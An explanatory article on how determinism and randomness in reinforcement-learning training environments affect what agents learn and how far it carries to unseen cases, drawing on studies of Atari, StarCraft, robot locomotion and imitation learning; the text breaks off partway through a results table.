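# Deterministic and Stochastic Training Environments, and How Far Behaviour Learned in Simulation Extends

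## What makes a training environment deterministic or stochastic, and what counts as an unseen case?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and a numerical reward scores the result. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots and language models that operate software in this way. Most of the training happens in simulation, where attempts are inexpensive and crashes do no damage. The simulator's designer has to decide whether the same actions should always have the same results or chance should play a part. This choice affects what the agent learns, and so how reliable it is in situations it did not meet in training.

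### Crossing the ice

In *Frozen Lake*, a toy problem from Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments, a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. Four of the sixteen squares are holes. The state, s, is the player's square, numbered 0 to 15 row by row. The action, a, is a move left, down, right or up. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. One run of the game is an episode, which ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves.

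A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and it may put all the probability on one action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step before it, where γ is a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.

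The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, where "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. In Frozen Lake, a slipperiness setting changes P. With slipperiness off, the player moves in the chosen direction. With slipperiness on, at the default setting, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slides to either side with probability 1/3 each. A programmer can also set the probability of moving in the chosen direction to, say, 3/4, which leaves 1/8 for each side.

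The switch changes which moves are good. Square 6 lies between two holes, one on its left and one on its right:

| Move chosen on square 6 | Chance of falling, no slipping | Chance of falling, success rate 1/3 | Chance of falling, success rate 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Left, towards a hole | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

On very slippery ice, steering straight at a hole is safer because two of the three possible outcomes carry the player past it. A policy trained on ice that isn't slippery would never try this.

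An environment is deterministic when, for every state s and action a, there is a single next state s′ with P(s′ | s, a) = 1 and the reward is fixed too. It is stochastic when the same state and action can lead to different outcomes. The standard real example of a deterministic environment is the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for training agents on Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the original console had no source of randomness and that each game on the platform began in the same state, so an agent could score well by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves (an open-loop policy).

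### Where chance can enter

The slippery ice puts chance into the dynamics, but it could enter the same small game in other places:

- The start state: the player could begin on a random frozen square.
- The reward: the goal could pay 1 on some days and nothing on others.
- The observations: fog could make the player misread its position.
- The task or level: a generator could lay out a new map for each episode. Gymnasium supplies one, and it always leaves a path to the goal.
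- Other agents: a second skater could get in the way.
- The policy: the player could choose its own moves partly at random.

Real simulators mix random and deterministic parts. ManiSkill, a simulator for robots that handle objects, can vary the objects' shapes, positions and textures whenever an episode restarts, according to its *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*. This makes the task, the start state and the observations random, but the physics may stay entirely deterministic from then on.

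Other agents are a source of randomness only if their behaviour is random. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while five enemies patrol it. By default their enemies follow a fixed schedule, so they add no randomness, whereas a human opponent could act unpredictably.

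A deterministic environment can also look random when the agent sees only part of its state, a condition called partial observability. An MDP with this condition is called a POMDP. Machado and colleagues distinguish the true state of an Atari game, which is held in 1024 bits of memory, from the picture on the screen. A single picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so two situations that look identical to the agent can continue differently. Programmers usually fix this by giving the agent several recent frames at once.

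Randomness in the policy does not make a deterministic environment stochastic, because the same actions would still produce the same results. It is the only kind of randomness that stays with the agent in a new environment, and the developer can turn it off after training.

### What a seed does

Computers rarely use true randomness. A random-number generator starts from a number called the seed and computes a sequence that looks random, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence. So whether a simulator is deterministic depends partly on who knows or controls the seed.

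*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows how to rewrite any stochastic decision process as one with deterministic transitions, using a function g(s, a, p), where p is a random number between 0 and 1. If an action leads to s′ with probability 1/3 and to s″ with probability 2/3, g returns s′ when p is at most 1/3 and s″ otherwise. The method draws all the random numbers before the episode begins and includes them in the state, which becomes (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …). Each step uses up one number, so every transition is deterministic and the only randomness is in the start state. An agent that sees only s, and not the random numbers, earns the same expected return as in the original process.

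On the lake, the seed determines the list of slips. If a programmer reuses one seed for every episode, the third move always slips the same way, and a player who repeats a sequence of moves repeats the whole episode. The outcome of a move still depends on both the square and the move number, since the player may stand on the same square at move 3 in one attempt and at move 8 in another. If each episode uses a new seed that is hidden from the player, the same code produces a lake that is stochastic for all the player's purposes.

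People in the field therefore use the words differently. In Gymnasium's *Register and Make*, an environment is "nondeterministic" only if its observations cannot be repeated from the same initial state, random generator state and actions. By that definition, slippery ice is not nondeterministic. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider treating every stochastic environment as a collection of deterministic ones, one per seed, but reject the idea because nobody controls the noise outside a simulator. Their choice seems right for judging an agent, but the seed-by-seed view is still useful when a training run used only a handful of seeds.

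Even a fixed seed does not guarantee that a run will repeat exactly. Isaac Lab is a framework for training robots in simulation on graphics processors. Its *Reproducibility and Determinism* says that the same hardware and software version give identical results for rigid and jointed bodies, but does not guarantee this for cloth or soft bodies, and that a different machine may round numbers differently. Changing physical parameters mid-run can alter the order of the processor's calculations, which changes the last few bits of the results. Over thousands of simulated environments and frames, these small differences can grow until the runs diverge.

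### Deterministic but hard to predict

Chaos theory explains how the last few bits can matter so much. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, yet two almost identical starting points end up far apart. If the initial distance is δ, the distance after time t is roughly δ·e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ usually indicates chaos, and its reciprocal, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, the rough horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) criticise reinforcement-learning researchers for often conflating chaos with randomness. One of their examples is the logistic map, s_{t+1} = m·s_t·(1 − s_t). At m = 4 a small error doubles at each step on average, so a discrepancy of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, becomes roughly as large as the result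 itself after about fifty steps.

Trained agents can make motion chaotic even in a deterministic environment. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for simulated bodies in deterministic environments, using three algorithms and three training runs per algorithm on each task. In the four more complex tasks, which involve a walking figure and a running "cheetah", every algorithm produced chaotic motion, in which an arbitrarily small change in the body's state led to an exponentially different trajectory. So a deterministic simulator with a perfect reset will replay a fixed list of actions exactly, but the same list may fail if the starting state differs in the sixteenth decimal place.

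Chess also shows that determinism alone does not make memorising possible. The rules fix the board after every move, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, too many for any player to store a reply to each. An agent can memorise its way through a deterministic environment when the environment is small, or when a fixed start and a fixed opponent confine the agent to a small part of it.

### Chance in the world and ignorance of it

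A player can fall into a hole by slipping or by walking into one on an unfamiliar map. Slips happen by chance, and no amount of practice would eliminate them. Falls caused by not knowing the map can happen even on ice that isn't slippery, and practice on more maps could prevent them.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent's limited knowledge can call for the same sort of behaviour as randomness in its environment. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading earns more reward there and training favours it. In a new zoo, it should peek instead if it reads new maps correctly less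 than 95% of the time. This can happen even though the map contains the answer, because the robot has trained in too few zoos to read it reliably.

They also tested this with an agent that sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. The agent loses 1 point for a wrong guess and tries again with the same picture; a right guess ends the episode. An agent trained with a standard algorithm called DQN (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is the best possible policy on pictures it knows. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. Two variants performed the same in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination. With ten categories, an agent using elimination can lose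 at most 9 points.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by supposing that the learner holds a probability distribution over all the environments consistent with its training data. Each test episode then amounts to drawing one of these environments without telling the agent which. Much as in Ng and Jordan's construction, something the agent can't see is settled before the episode begins, but here it is a fact about the world. They prove that a policy's expected return under this hidden draw equals its expected return at test time, assuming that the true environment comes from the distribution the learner started with. For a physical robot, nobody knows that distribution. Even without that assumption, an agent that has seen only part of a fully visible, fully deterministic environment can still need to hedge.

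### Three kinds of unseen case

"Unseen" has at least three meanings, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

An agent may meet new states in an environment it trained on, as when the player stands on a square of the same lake map that it never visited in training. Witty and colleagues divide such states by how the agent could get there. On-policy states are those it reaches by following its own policy, off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently, and unreachable states are legitimate but lie on no path from the start. In their grid example, the agent moves one column to the right at every step, so it can never reach the top left corner, though that would be a valid starting position. To test an agent on an unreachable state in Amidar, they filled in one line segment before play began and changed nothing else. Although this simple change left the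 agent slightly nearer to finishing the level, its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. This result comes from one agent on one modified board, chosen to illustrate a wider set of experiments.

An agent may instead meet new cases from the same distribution. A case is one version of the task, such as a level, and here the same generator makes the training and test levels. Kirk and colleagues describe the usual example, Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that OpenAI built. A seed determines each level, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and the test draws on every level the generator can make. New cases are a fair test only if the agent can perceive what is new about them. The equivalent test for Frozen Lake, using maps from Gymnasium's generator, would not meet this condition, because the player observes only its own square number and could never learn to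 read a new map. At best it would learn a route that is good on average.

Lastly, the distribution may change. For example, the generator might leave 60% of squares frozen instead of 80%, the ice might become slicker than it ever was in training, or a robot might move from the simulator to a real floor. Randomness in training does not guarantee that learned behaviour will carry over to such cases, since it is easy to construct environments in which nothing learned on the training cases helps with the new ones. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states, for example through new layouts, and only 19 vary the dynamics.

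### Interpolation and extrapolation

When training cases differ in a numerical property, such as a length or a friction coefficient, performance on new cases inside the training range is interpolation, and performance outside it is extrapolation. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests both with a simulated pendulum that the agent must hold upright. The standard pendulum has length 1. In the varied version, each training episode uses a length drawn from between 0.75 and 1.25. A pendulum of length 1.1 tests interpolation, even if no training episode used exactly that length. Lengths from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 1.25 to 1.5 test extrapolation.

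They ran such tests on six control tasks. For PPO, a common training algorithm, the average success rate was 78% when agents trained and tested on the standard version, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. Results varied widely by task and algorithm. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO's three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%, while another algorithm, A2C, balanced a pole on a cart with 100% success in interpolation and 94% in extrapolation. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean over three pairings of training and test conditions. One of these trains on the standard version and tests on the moderate range, so the score does not measure only extreme cases. Their "deterministic" version of a task has fixed physical parameters, which is a narrower claim than the definition of a deterministic environment above.

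Researchers also use these terms differently. Witty and colleagues use "interpolation" for off-policy states and "extrapolation" for unreachable ones, so both terms refer to states within one environment rather than to ranges of training cases.

When two or more quantities vary, "inside the range" becomes ambiguous. Suppose some training episodes vary the pendulum's length at standard mass, and others vary its mass at standard length. The agent has then trained on slightly long pendulums and slightly heavy ones, but never on one that is both. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

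## How can an agent master a deterministic environment without learning to react to it?

If every episode in a deterministic environment starts from the same state, in both training and testing, an agent need never encounter a state it did not see in training. It can get the highest possible score by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, without using its observations.

### Why a fixed list of moves can be optimal

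Suppose every episode begins in the same state and lasts at most T steps, the agent has a finite number of actions to choose from, and the transitions and rewards are deterministic. Then each sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T has exactly one return, J(a₁, …, a_T).

Any policy, even one that sees the full state, remembers everything and sometimes chooses at random, plays some list of actions in each episode. If it plays list i with probability pᵢ, and Jᵢ is that list's return, its expected return is the sum of pᵢJᵢ over all lists. This is a weighted average of the lists' returns, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The list with the highest return is therefore at least as good as any policy, and an agent can play it knowing only the current time step.

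In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) describe how a team can master a deterministic environment by playing a fixed list of joint actions. Each agent needs only the time step and its own identity to find its next action in the list. How much of the state the agents can see doesn't matter, because the list doesn't depend on it.

In Frozen Lake without slipping, an optimal list of moves is down, down, right, down, right, right. On the slippery ice, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3, the same list reaches the goal only 3 times in 729, or 0.4%, because only three six-move routes to the goal avoid the holes and each has a 1 in 729 chance of occurring. If every episode uses the same random seed, though, some fixed list of moves is optimal again.

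The proof shows that a best list of actions exists, but gives no practical way to find it. An Atari agent that chooses among 18 joystick actions every fifth frame makes up to 3,600 choices in a five-minute game, so there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible lists.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that searches this space without making any attempt to understand the game. It stores a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, meaning the complete sequence of actions and observations up to that point. Two histories that lead to the same screen are still separate nodes. The algorithm works as follows:

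1. Begin at the root. At each node, take the action with the highest stored value. Occasionally take a random action instead, with probability 0.005/log(n + 2) at a node that the agent has visited n times.
2. After an action that is new at that node, add a node for the resulting history and record the reward.
3. When the game ends, go back along the path to the root. At each step, set the value of the action taken to its reward plus the highest value stored at the next node. Actions that the agent has never tried there count as minus infinity.
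4. Play again from the root.

Suppose the best game so far scored 500, and a random action 200 steps into the next game leads to a score of 650. The update carries the 650 back to the root, and later games follow the new path to its end. If the random action had led to 300, the old path would have kept the higher value and the agent would have returned to it.

One sample of each action is enough because the same action after the same history always has the same result. Every stored value is a score that the agent has achieved and can achieve again, so it is a lower bound on the best possible score from that point. In a random environment, the algorithm would need many samples of each action to estimate an average. These would be hard to collect because the probability of reaching the same history twice shrinks exponentially with the history's length.

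The Brute also relies on the fact that most single actions in Atari games hardly matter. A random departure seldom ruins a good path, so the search can stay close to the best one. Under an evaluation protocol from an earlier study, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a later version of the same idea, which its developers came up with before learning that the approach already had a name. Their depth-first search on deterministic Frogger copies the emulator at every frame and tries each of five actions from there. It reached a score of 8, which means crossing the road and two rows of the river, in 35 simulated steps and 90 seconds on a mid-range desktop computer. The Brute needs fewer simulator features, since it only restarts the game and never copies it midway.

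### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted noise that would defeat this kind of memorising but keep tasks about as hard as before for other agents. They used sticky actions. At each frame, the environment repeats the previous action with probability ς, called the stickiness parameter, and otherwise executes the agent's new action.

They set ς to 0.25. A new action then takes effect on time with probability 75%, one frame late with probability 19% and two frames late with probability 5%. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, and the platform's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, gives 0.25 as the highest value at which human players noticed no lag. The agent can also choose a new action while an old one persists. In Q\*bert, where a wrong hop off the pyramid costs a life, it can stop pressing the joystick before it reaches the edge and will probably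 be safe. Replacing its choices with random actions instead would sometimes push it off.

To test the idea, they trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | The Brute, no noise | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
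| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but far less on the other three games. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score on all five games, while DQN's scores changed little. Sticky actions also lowered the scores of Sarsa(λ), a reactive agent that used hand-designed visual features, by 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders.

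These agents learned under the same noise they faced at the end, so the Brute's collapse is a failure to learn. Each delayed action can send the game down a branch that the tree doesn't contain, where the stored values are useless.

A finished list of moves can fail when noise is added afterwards. Suppose the list contains m changes of action that must each take effect on the exact frame, and each has a 75% chance of doing so. All of them succeed with probability 0.75^m, which is 0.3% for m = 20 and about 3 in 10 trillion for m = 100. Timing in real games is less strict. If every change may come one frame late, the probability for each rises to 1 − 0.25², or about 94%, and the list works 28% of the time with 20 changes but less than 0.2% of the time with 100. An agent that watches the screen does better because it can correct for a late move after seeing its effect.

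Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, had already run an experiment of this kind. They compared two agents whose neural networks came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best performers. One had evolved on deterministic games and was known to memorise. The other had evolved on games in which 0.5% of its actions were random, and it scored lower when there was no noise. The two agents then played 61 Atari games under three kinds of disturbance:

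- *Random starts.* The game ran for between 0 and 499 frames before the agent took control. This changed the memoriser's score on every game except one where it always scored zero, but it also did a lot of harm to the noise-trained agent.
- *Random actions.* Replacing as few as 0.5% of actions was enough to derail the memoriser.
- *Repeated actions.* Repeating the last action at random hurt the memoriser just as much, and had very little effect on the noise-trained agent.

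Hausknecht and Stone preferred repeated actions for this reason, and sticky actions are the same mechanism. They evaluated each agent only once on each game at each noise level, though the contrast is large.

They also explain why determinism was never a problem for human players. Many cartridges contained a pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed, and the game drew a number from it on every frame, including the title screen. A person takes an unpredictable time to press start, so play begins at a different point in the generator's sequence each time. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same numbers in every game.

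Random starts at test time can therefore reveal that an agent trained from a single start has memorised its actions. Machado and colleagues argue that random starts are too weak as a general remedy, because the game stays deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute still do well. If there are 30 possible starts, an agent can store 30 lists of actions and pick one after seeing the opening frames. In Freeway, waiting before the first move has no effect.

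Sticky actions have been the default on the Atari platform since version 0.5.0, but deterministic versions remain in use. The Farama Foundation lists a repeat probability of 25% for environments labelled v0 and v5, and 0% for v4. Some researchers turn the noise off on purpose. *Go-Explore* first searches the deterministic game, then trains the agent to handle noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) evaluates agents on deterministic games so that any change in score comes from the altered graphics or rules under study. It also reports results with sticky actions.

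### StarCraft teams that see only the clock

The Brute was built to exploit determinism, but ordinary learning algorithms can end up exploiting it too, even on a benchmark that nobody designed to be memorised. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has 14 battle scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team has to defeat an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. By 2022, algorithms were winning almost every battle in most scenarios, and researchers had cited the benchmark more than 600 times.

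Every SMAC map has fixed unit types and starting positions. Ellis and colleagues suspected that this left agents with little to react to, so they trained teams whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity, with no information about enemy positions or the agent's own health. The training algorithm still had access to the full state of the battle, as is usual in this field.

The blind teams did worse overall, but much better than one would expect. On four maps, blind teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, were indistinguishable from teams with normal observations. On others, including one with 27 units against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. The researchers then tried a second algorithm, QMIX, on the maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved. With one algorithm or the other, blind teams learned a good policy on all but four maps.

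Ellis and colleagues also examined what the trained QMIX networks had learned. QMIX estimates a value for the team's joint action, and they trained another network to predict that value with all information about the battle hidden except the time. The prediction error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. So even when agents could observe the battle, their value estimates depended mostly on the time.

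The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the team's unit types and starting positions in each episode and gives units their true attack and sight ranges. The blind version of MAPPO learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, including those where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX won often. This shows that no single list of actions works for all the starts. It doesn't directly test an agent that stores a separate list for each start, because the blind agents couldn't see their start. But because every unit's position is random, a start almost never recurs, and there are far too many to store a list for each.

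The results on the four difficult maps in the original SMAC are harder to interpret. The blind teams may have failed because those battles are random enough to require agents to react, or because a good list of actions exists and the algorithms could not find it.

### When observations help only with the search

A physical experiment shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to spin a cylinder in a tabletop water channel to raise or lower its drag, the force the flow exerts on it. The water's motion is chaotic. They did ten training runs for each condition, each with 60 one-minute episodes.

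An agent that received a live map of the flow behind the cylinder learned to raise drag by 25.5% and to lower it by 32.4%. Terpin and D'Andrea then let the water settle as it had before the original episode and replayed the agent's recorded actions without observations. The replays worked nearly as well, raising drag by 23.2% and lowering it by 32.1%.

They also trained agents without the flow map, though these still had a drag reading and feedback from the motor. These agents learned to lower drag by 31.4%, but none of the ten runs learned to raise it, and the average change was only 1.8%. The likely reason is that drag usually drops when the cylinder starts to move, even in episodes where it later rises, so an agent that can't see the flow is discouraged early from the behaviour that would raise drag. An agent without the flow map may therefore fail to learn a task that a fixed list of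 actions can perform.

It is also surprising that live control and replay perform almost equally well in a chaotic system. The reward here is drag averaged over a minute, and that average can be stable even when the details of the flow vary.

### Open-loop baselines for robots

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, asked how well simulated bodies can walk, run or swim when the policy ignores the body's state. Each joint follows a wave:

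q(t) = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

q is the joint's target angle, a is the size of its oscillation, b is the centre of that oscillation, φ is its timing relative to the other joints, and θ advances at one speed in the swing phase and another in the stance phase. An optimiser tunes about a dozen such numbers using only each episode's total reward, and the whole movement can be computed in advance.

On five standard tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO, which used 800 times as many parameters. They did worse than SAC, a stronger algorithm, on every task except swimming. A policy can therefore score at PPO's level on these tasks without using observations, so the score alone is weak evidence that a policy has learned to balance or react. PPO's policies may still use their observations.

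The oscillators did not use observations, which was sometimes an advantage. Noise in one sensor, or its failure, badly damaged SAC's performance but had no effect on theirs. Random pushes did reduce their performance, because they could not respond. On a real cat-sized robot with springs in its joints, the speed of SAC's policy fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow well. An open-loop policy can therefore be robust if the movement itself is stable. The oscillators also received some lower-level feedback, because a standard controller at each joint turned the target angles into forces.

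Replaying recorded actions is less reliable when a robot handles objects. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robot hands, tests this by restoring the exact starting state of a successful demonstration and replaying its actions. Of 4,112 demonstrations, 78% succeeded again. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things but 65% for insertion and assembly, where the hand stays in contact with objects for longer. Since the simulator build was the same, a plausible cause is small numerical differences, which chaotic systems amplify.

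*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) found that replaying a recorded trajectory on real robots worked for a large variety of everyday tasks. It often failed when the robot had to adapt during the movement, as in folding fabric. It also failed when the robot gripped an object slightly differently than in the demonstration, because replay could not correct the error afterwards.

### What a high score leaves open

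All of this shows what an agent could do in an environment without noise, not what any particular agent has done. A network trained on deterministic Atari games receives the screen at every step and may well use it. DQN's steady scores in the table above don't rule this in or out, because the DQN agents that did well with sticky actions had also trained with them. The scores show that DQN can learn to react when it has to, but not whether it also learned to react in the deterministic games.

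Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, make the same distinction with a driving test. If learners can pass the written test by memorising the answer key, passing is not evidence of driving ability, though those who pass may still be good drivers. The researchers built a small model that can't read and tested it on LIBERO, a popular benchmark in which robots follow written instructions. They gave the model a number for each task in place of the instruction. It scored 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four parts of the benchmark, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. The model uses the camera, so it is not open-loop, but it never needs to understand language.

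Finding out what an agent relies on requires changing something it should respond to. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with three robot models that scored above 90% on LIBERO. When they moved the target object, the arm reached for the old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and it moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was a string of random letters. When positions changed, two of the models dropped to 0% success, while the strongest, Pi0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

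Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memorised action sequences, and the empty-handed grasps are hard to explain otherwise. Jiang and colleagues object that many of the altered scenes lie outside the training data, so scores could also fall because a model that does react to what it sees generalises poorly. They ran a stricter test on another benchmark, CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks. Its official test always places the blocks in the same positions, although the training data varies them. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, one model, X-VLA, fell from 4.17 completed tasks per chain to 3.14. It would have lost less if it responded fully to where the blocks are, and more if it only replayed a fixed list of actions.

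## How does randomness change which situations an agent learns from?

A learning algorithm can adjust a policy only on the states in its training data. The policy still outputs an action in any other state, but nothing in training has made that action a good one. State coverage, the share of possible situations that the training data includes, therefore limits where a policy is reliable. Randomness is one of the main ways to increase coverage.

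### From a path to a region

On Frozen Lake without slipping, a player who repeats the same six moves to the goal visits the same seven squares in every episode. On the slippery ice, a player following the best policy can end up on any of the twelve squares that aren't holes, because it keeps sliding off its route. The learning algorithm then gets data from all twelve, including how to get back from a square the player reached by accident.

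Even in a deterministic environment, training rarely follows a single path, because most algorithms make the agent try some actions at random. But these actions mostly lead to states close to the usual path, since reaching a more distant state can take several particular random actions in a row. If each has a 5% probability, one attempt in 20 reaches a state that requires one such action, compared with one in 400 for two actions and about one in 3 million for five. Most possible states therefore go unvisited.

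### Small errors over long tasks

The width of the band matters most when a task is long. The clearest theory on this comes from imitation learning, in which an agent copies a demonstrator (the expert) instead of learning from rewards. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, records the states the expert visited and the actions it chose, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. An expert who drives well never shows how to get back from the edge of the road. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that a self-driving car trained this way in the 1980s would steer towards the edge and fail to recover.

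Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and that the bound on their cost grows with the square of the task's length. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that each wrong step costs at most 1, and that the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in states the expert visits. The task lasts T steps. If the learner makes its first mistake at step t, it may land in a state that no demonstration included, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

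ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of εT².

If the learner has also trained on the states its own mistakes lead to, and can get back on course within k steps, each mistake leads to at most about k wrong steps, and the total is on the order of εT for a fixed k. With an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000 and a task length T of 1,000 steps, the worst case is about 50 wrong steps without recovery and about 0.5 with recovery within five steps. Doubling the length of the task raises these figures to about 200 and 1.

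The εT² figure is a worst case, and a learner that drifts slightly off course may well continue to act sensibly. The εT figure depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. In Frozen Lake, a player who falls into a hole can't climb out, no matter how much data about holes it was trained on.

### Adding noise to the demonstrator

The obvious way to collect data about the learner's mistakes is to let it make them. In a method called DAgger, the robot runs its current policy and the expert supplies the right action for each state the robot visits. Laskey and colleagues point out that this is tedious for people, can take a physical robot into dangerous states, and requires repeated retraining. Their alternative, DART, leaves the expert in control and disturbs the expert:

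1. The expert performs the task while a program adds random noise to the controls. The robot goes slightly off course and the expert has to bring it back.
2. The robot trains on these demonstrations, using the actions the expert intended and not the noisy ones.
3. The program measures how the trained robot's actions differ from the expert's, and gives the noise the same shape. If the robot tends to err in one direction, the noise becomes larger in that direction. A guess about the robot's final error sets the overall size.
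4. The expert gives more demonstrations with the new noise, and the robot retrains on everything.

They support this by bounding the gap between the robot's total error on the demonstrations and on its own runs. The gap is at most T·√(D/2), where T is the number of steps in a run and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the robot's paths differ from the demonstrated ones. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the robot does something the expert never would. Gaussian noise makes D finite by giving every path some probability. However, any amount of Gaussian noise does this, and the total error can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is only informative when D is below 2. The case for DART therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

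Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated bodies, using an already trained policy as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning did worse on the walker and the humanoid. On the humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned over 80% less than the expert. Adding equal noise in all directions, without the fitting step, worked badly.

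They also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The researchers trained each policy on 40 demonstrations and tested it from 20 starting arrangements. Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. Doubling the noise setting reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the people found it harder to demonstrate well. According to the paper's analysis, noise brings no benefit if the robot has enough data to copy the expert perfectly.

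### Starting in more places

A designer can also widen coverage without changing the dynamics, by starting episodes in more varied states. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tried this on standard simulated bodies in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. The usual benchmarks start each episode in almost the same pose, and many end it as soon as the body falls, so the data contains no examples of getting up. A walker trained on such a benchmark moved very well from its usual start, but a small push made it fall, and it stayed down. Its actions had included random noise throughout training, so this noise was not enough to teach recovery.

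The researchers then started some of the walker's episodes with it lying on the ground, and gave the swimmer a random heading. In tests, they pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second and turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees either way. None of the policies had met these disturbances in training, so any ability to withstand them had to come from the states they had visited. Policies trained from varied starts travelled furthest. However, the new tasks also differed from the standard benchmark in rewarding the bodies for getting up or turning back, and in some of the bodies' masses and strengths.

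Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs. They trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds, each of which fixes a starting state, and tested them on 100 others. In the Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position also depends on the seed. The table gives average test scores, where closer to zero is better. It includes tests in which they multiplied the starting state by 20 or 100, and one in which they added noise to the agent's observations.

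| Training seeds | Usual starts | Starts multiplied by 20 | Starts multiplied by 100 | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 | −115 |
| 2 | −75 | −78 | −85 | −100 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 | −106 |
| 10 | −54 | −57 | −71 | −103 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

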